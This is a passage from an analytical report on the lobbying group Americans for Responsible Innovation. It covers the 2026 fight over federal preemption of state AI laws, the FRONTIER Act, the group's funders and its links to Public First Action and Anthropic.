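On 3 March 2026, 51 Republican state legislators wrote to Trump asking him to stop blocking state AI bills, after reports that his administration had opposed Republican-backed bills in Utah and Florida. ARI publicized the letter in Rocco's *50+ GOP Lawmakers Urge Trump to Allow States to Lead on AI*, which doesn't say who organized it.

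On 20 March, two days after Carson's testimony, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would preempt state laws. In MacKenzie's *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws*, Carson called the plan "Mad Max for the AI industry". He mainly objected that it would ban state AI laws while urging Congress not to create new "open-ended" liability for harm to children.

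### The Massachusetts campaign

The Great American AI Act came out as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. It would have preempted for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but let states regulate how people deploy and use them.

The draft would have made federal frontier safety rules a ceiling, replacing the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Rep. Lori Trahan's office, in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), described this as raising the leading state laws to national standards. For other rules on AI development, the draft was closer to a moratorium. California would have lost its requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock thought Texas would almost certainly lose its ban on building AI to produce child sexual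 abuse material, and noted that the draft offered no child safety provisions in return.

In the month before the draft appeared, ARI and groups including Public Citizen, Demand Progress and Massachusetts Indivisible gathered thousands of petitions from voters in Trahan's home state, according to MacKenzie's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*. The week the draft appeared, ARI also began running advertisements there urging Trahan "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation".

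Trahan was a sensible target because Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption, and without Trahan he would have lost his main claim to a bipartisan bill. But the advertisements' phrase "a ban on state AI legislation" was too broad, because the draft covered only development. Trahan argued in defense that states would keep their authority over discrimination, deception and consumer harm, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*.

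That defense could also fail. Bullock expected courts to look at what a state law does, whatever its wording. He cited a case in which the Supreme Court rejected a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. Similarly, a state rule on chatbots might count as a rule on development if a company could comply only by retraining its model.

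In a letter on 16 June, more than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states asked Congress to reject the draft's preemption. Axios counted 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent. ARI's role is clearer here than in 2025. StateScoop reports that ARI assembled the letter, and a summary from The Hill on ARI's news page credits it jointly to ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI. The list of signers published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) has 28 names from Vermont but only four from Massachusetts, so it is weak evidence of what lawmakers in Trahan's home state think.

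The lawmakers wrote that the draft would override state laws "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". This complaint was fair about child safety but wrong about frontier safety, where Bullock thought the federal rules would be a significant upgrade.

ARI also hosted a press conference with union leaders, civil rights advocates and legal scholars. By then Trahan faced wide opposition. Massachusetts groups including Common Cause and the Disability Law Center sent a letter on 17 June. More than 130 groups also wrote to Congress, as Common Dreams reported in *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

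### From a ceiling to a floor

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with a narrower clause. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate deployment and use, apply their general laws, and set rules for their own AI purchases. State attorneys general could opt in to help enforce the act.

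The clause still set a ceiling on state laws. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, it was aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws, although the word "new" could suggest that existing duties would survive. The June draft's preemption would have ended after three years, but the office's summary of the new bill mentions no expiry date. The clause therefore covered far fewer laws than the draft but may have been permanent. It came close to the one-to-one trade that Bullock had said he would accept, and in a statement published by Capitol Releases he called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". ARI acknowledged the improvement but kept asking for a floor, including in its September letter to Senate leaders.

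On 10 September ARI also launched its 50-state initiative. It is hiring staff to find bills early, advise state lawmakers and push for AI safeguards, according to Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* (2026). Carson said industry was already "investing heavily and moving fast" in the states. In Connecticut, for example, CCIA had opposed a broad AI bill at a hearing and then asked the governor to veto it, but the governor signed it.

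The initiative lets ARI make progress while Congress is stuck, and more state laws might push developers to accept federal rules. But those laws could also strengthen the case for preemption if each state adds its own requirements, and ARI will then have helped create the inconsistency it warns about in its principles. The complaint about a patchwork will be weaker if ARI's staff help states pass similar laws, as California, New York and Illinois largely did on transparency.

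On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would let a state keep the 24-hour deadline in the earlier example. This was ARI's main request on state law. ARI also proposes excusing developers from weaker state duties, but it is unclear whether the bill would do so because Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

### How much of this was ARI's doing

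ARI has a better claim to credit for Trahan's changes than for the 2025 Senate vote. The moratorium was opposed by 99 senators and by attorneys general and state lawmakers from both parties, so the result would probably have been the same without ARI. The state officials, including Republicans in Utah and Florida, already had their own reasons to object, since Congress was proposing to take away their power to write their own AI laws. ARI helped them act together and gave their views more publicity.

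In Massachusetts, ARI chose the right member of Congress to pressure and started early. The FRONTIER Act's clause was much narrower than the draft's, and Trahan's office said seven weeks of feedback had led to the change. ARI's campaign was part of that feedback, but so were objections from House Democrats and from legal experts such as Bullock, who identified specific faults in the wording.

The midterm elections, which gave Democrats a majority in the next House, had more influence on the November revision. Trahan published it 16 days after the vote. Axios had predicted in June that if Democrats won the House, their own AI framework would probably become the main basis for legislation, with fewer concessions on preemption. After the election, Trahan had less need to compromise with Obernolte and more reason to write a bill that other Democrats could support. Partly because of ARI, those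 Democrats expected such a bill to include a floor.

It is also much easier to block a bill in Congress than to pass one. This helped ARI when it opposed preemption, but it now makes a federal floor harder to pass. The new members want stricter AI rules, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any bill would have to survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation.

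## Who pays for ARI, and the dispute over its independence

An advocacy group's independence can mean that it refuses money from the companies it wants to regulate, that its donors let the staff choose what to work on, or that its leaders hold no other position that conflicts with the job. ARI does fairly well on refusing corporate money, but outsiders have little way to check its claim about donor control. Carson's second role, at Public First Action, creates a conflict of interest, whether or not it has changed anything ARI does.

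### Donors and revenue

ARI names three organizations among its supporters: Coefficient Giving (a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy), Omidyar Network (established by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar), and Inclusive Abundance Action. It also names a few individuals, including Carson and Gastfriend. The list gives no amounts and may be incomplete.

Open Philanthropy recommended a $3 million grant to ARI over two years for general support. According to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Responsible Innovation General Support*, it recommended the same amount for ARI's sister charity. The charity's officer list on Siviq, a data site, shows that Carson and Gastfriend run it too.

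Lucidodata's *Americans for Responsible Innovation Ltd* puts ARI's revenue at $502,000 in 2023 and $5.2 million in 2024. Holdings' *Center For Responsible Innovation Ltd* gives $4.6 million for the charity, apparently also for 2024. Assuming both grants began in 2024, Open Philanthropy supplied about 31% of the two groups' combined revenue if it paid them in equal halves, or about 61% if it paid everything at once, so losing this donor would have hurt their finances in either case.

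ARI has probably raised more since then, because its staff of nearly 40 may well cost more than its 2024 revenue. According to a machine-written profile on the fundraising site Impala, $16.8 million of ARI's money came from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. But the same profile lists ARI's total revenue as about $500,000, so the larger figure is unreliable without a tax filing to support it.

ARI refuses money from for-profit corporations, which rules out direct gifts from AI developers but not money that people made by investing in them. Coefficient Giving gets most of its funds from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021 and promised to put any returns into philanthropy.

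That promise keeps Moskovitz from profiting personally, but if Anthropic does well, there is still more money for the causes Moskovitz supports, including ARI's. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, described the next wave of AI safety funding as dependent on AI companies' stock listings. ARI's funding may therefore be indirectly linked to the industry even if no company funds it directly.

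### Why effective altruists fund AI policy

Coefficient Giving has close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities they consider most effective. Typical early causes were malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare. According to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026), AI safety later became a major focus, particularly among "longtermists", who give high priority to protecting future generations from catastrophe.

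Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would kill eight billion people and that $10 million of advocacy lowers its probability by one in a million. On average, the advocacy would save 8,000 lives at $1,250 each, not counting future generations. A donor could think the catastrophe unlikely and still consider this an excellent use of money.

The weak point is the one-in-a-million figure, which nobody knows how to measure. If the true figure is one in a billion, each life costs $1.25 million and the donor should probably have bought malaria nets instead. Policy work also appeals to these donors because a law can bind every developer, including those that don't share their worries.

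### The criticism of ARI's donors

Politico's article appeared in autumn 2023, before ARI's public launch, so the critics it quoted were describing a network of grantees that ARI later joined. Open Philanthropy was then paying for AI fellows in congressional offices through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that a focus on existential danger would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-authored the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the movement's focus on cataclysmic AI risk "speculative science fiction".

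This criticism fits ARI only in part. ARI also lobbies on deepfakes, scams and companion chatbots, and the law it often cites as a success concerns sexual exploitation. But its most detailed proposal, the August blueprint, addresses severe risks from frontier models, and its five risk domains do not include bias or privacy. A critic like Raji could reasonably say that ARI's broad list of issues wins it allies, while its most ambitious policy addresses its donors' main concern.

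Raji also thought that a licensing system for advanced AI would favor the largest companies, because few others could comply. "It concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further," Raji told Politico. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules aimed at frontier models would burden companies that have vast resources and so give smaller ones an advantage.

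On this point ARI's blueprint is closer to Levine's description. It has no licensing step and exempts any developer that spends less than $100 million a year on training. The problem arises for a company just above that line. If compliance cost every developer $10 million a year, it would add 10% to the training costs of a company that spends $100 million, but only 0.1% for one that spends $10 billion. Some of the work would presumably shrink with the size of the company, but every developer above the line would have to address the same five risk domains.

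*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that supports light regulation, also believes that regulation entrenches incumbents. The network's mission, quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), includes opposing both policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority" and their supporters. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. OpenAI is one of the largest incumbents, which makes it awkward for the network to champion small competitors.

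David Sacks, a Trump adviser and the administration's former AI czar, makes the broader accusation that organizations linked to effective altruism belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for regulation at the expense of American competitiveness, as Scribner reported. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that Sacks also suggested that an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which had set off new calls for AI reform, was "orchestrated". Sacks has political interests here too, since he backs Innovation Council Action, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. The nonprofit plans to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to oppose.

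Wang (2026) tried to document such a network in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, written for the Stanford Review, a student publication. Wang alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. The groups Wang traced include Encode, which helped organize the 2025 state lawmakers' letter alongside ARI. Wang's evidence is mostly past jobs, political donations, shared funders and accounts on an effective altruism forum.

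These links show that many people on this side of the debate know each other and get money from the same sources, but they don't show premeditation. The episode began with the Hugging Face break-in, which advocates could exploit but did not arrange. Groups that favor AI regulation also disagree about which candidates to support. ARI's PAC gave money to Senator Jon Husted, for example, while two others, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, worked to defeat him.

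These donors did not invent the public's concern about AI either. Forlini cites a poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. But ARI's named supporters are a few institutions and individuals, so a lawmaker who hears from ARI is hearing from a professional lobby rather than a popular movement, even if many voters share its views.

In its published response to these concerns, ARI says only that it is "run fully independently of our donors". The one fact supporting this is that Open Philanthropy gave ARI general support, which normally lets the recipient decide how to spend the money. But donors can influence a group without giving it instructions, because they can choose one whose views they already share and stop funding it if those views change.

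Another critic, Williams (2026), argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism has become too closely tied to AI companies and is too willing to let AI take charge of the future. Williams criticizes the movement as a whole, but someone who shares this view could find ARI's blueprint too weak, because it would let developers keep building more capable models as long as they met the standards and, unlike Schiff's bill, wouldn't require approval before release.

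### Public First Action

Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, announced Public First Action in November 2025. Like ARI, it is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, but it has three affiliated super PACs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First works with both parties. Carson leads the Democratic PAC and Stewart leads the Republican one, according to *Public First*, Citation Needed's entry in a campaign finance tracker.

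They created the network to counter Leading the Future, which had launched three months earlier with about $100 million. The two networks disagree less than their advertising suggests. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that both support some guardrails, including protections for children. They differ most over preemption, but Carson told CNBC that with a comprehensive federal approach, preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order". This view is close to ARI's stated position.

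On 12 February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) and many other outlets presented it as money for elections. In April, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Anthropic disclosed this only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a ban on political contributions by government contractors. Public First Action hadn't corrected the reports either, and Transformer wrote that the misunderstanding had probably helped the group look like a stronger rival to Leading the Future.

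The restriction matters less than it might seem. Tax rules generally require a 501(c)(4) to keep political activity below half of its spending. If Public First Action spent Anthropic's $20 million on educating the public, it could spend almost $20 million from other donors on elections and stay under that limit. Educational ads can also look a lot like campaign ads. One ad told voters that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked them to call him about AI safeguards.

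Anthropic's employees could give to the super PACs directly. Citation Needed lists about $3.2 million in employee donations, including $1 million from Dario Amodei, the chief executive.

By the end of June, Public First Action had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, and Anthropic had given nothing beyond its first $20 million. Jenkins (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, put Anthropic's total at $40 million by mid-August, so its second gift came between those dates. The spokesperson's April statement covered only the first gift.

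None of this money belongs to ARI, which doesn't list Public First Action as a donor. Public First Action had raised about 15 times ARI's 2024 revenue. ARI's pledge, as worded, would still allow a gift from Public First Action, which is a nonprofit, because the pledge excludes for-profit corporations. ARI could rule out such gifts by also refusing money from groups that AI companies fund.

Carson's position is the larger problem. He lobbies for binding rules on Anthropic through ARI, while his role at Public First Action gives him a reason to keep the company willing to donate. ARI's worry about capture applies here too, because an advocate who relies on an AI company for money could come to share the company's outlook.

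### What the election money achieved

The most expensive test came in June, in the Democratic primary for a safe House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had sponsored New York's frontier AI safety law. Several pro-regulation PACs spent about $19 million supporting him, including about $13 million from Carson's Jobs and Democracy PAC. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote.

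After winning, Lasher told both camps "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). But Lasher also promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores, so Leading the Future gained little for its $8 million. Carson said the fight had made AI safety a salient issue, according to an article that Encode reposted. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, was unimpressed and said "You only need to spin when you don't succeed."

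The general election on 3 November went better for Carson's side. Gage lists four winning Democrats whom Public First's network had supported: Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener. Four Republicans it backed lost, and one, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, won. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered, including a Senate race in South Carolina where it had spent $4.8 million. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

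Party explains most of this record. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so a group that had picked four Democrats and five Republicans at random might have done about as well. Even the exception, Ricketts, is hard to credit to Public First, whose Republican PAC had spent roughly $250,000 on him by April. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that a cryptocurrency network spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent. White also points out that super PACs can inflate their win rates by spending small sums on candidates who are certain to win, so a win rate means little unless we know how close the races were.

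AI probably mattered to voters. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but it calls the effect on congressional races unclear. In another poll, cited in *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centers as their most important issue. Both findings can be true if AI was one of many things voters disliked, and neither isolates the effect of advertising.

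### Whether ARI serves Anthropic's interests

Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, accuses Anthropic of a years-long campaign to amplify fears about AI and rig the industry's rules in its own favor. If that were right, Carson's two positions would make ARI an obvious tool for that campaign. One test of this is how ARI's main demands would affect Anthropic.

ARI and Anthropic agree on some things. Both want Congress to act, and Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that Anthropic has published its own blueprint for federal legislation. Rogelberg reports that Anthropic has endorsed AI regulation in California, and ARI defends such state laws. In 2023 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners", and ARI's blueprint doesn't include licensing.

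But several of ARI's demands would burden Anthropic. The government would set standards for what its safety framework must contain, which the company now decides itself. Passing every examination would not protect it from lawsuits, and it would have to meet stricter state rules as well as the federal ones. A company that wanted to use ARI to write favorable rules would presumably have asked first for a safe harbor and a single national standard.

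Chip controls are the part of ARI's program that most clearly suits Anthropic's business. They would hold back Chinese developers that compete with Anthropic, and Anthropic, which buys chips, would lose no sales. However, they would help OpenAI and Google in the same way.

The order of events also counts against the accusation. ARI asked for chip restrictions in April 2025 and fought the moratorium that summer, before Public First Action existed. In March 2026, a month after Anthropic's first gift, Carson was still open to liability safe harbors for companies that pass a review. By August, when Anthropic had given $40 million, ARI had ruled them out. If the gifts influenced ARI's liability policy, they made it less favorable to Anthropic.

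A fuller test would compare the two blueprints clause by clause, but even identical texts wouldn't prove influence, because ARI and Anthropic could have the same fears or listen to the same experts. Coefficient Giving's ties to Anthropic also predate Public First Action, so the order of events can't rule out influence through Coefficient Giving.

Written proposals also don't cover choices such as which bill to fight hardest or which company to criticize in public. In the July letter, for example, Carson asked for an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. That was a natural request after the break-in, and Anthropic had not disclosed its own incidents until that day. But the next time Carson has to decide whether to write such a letter about Anthropic, it will be one of the largest known donors to Carson's other organization.
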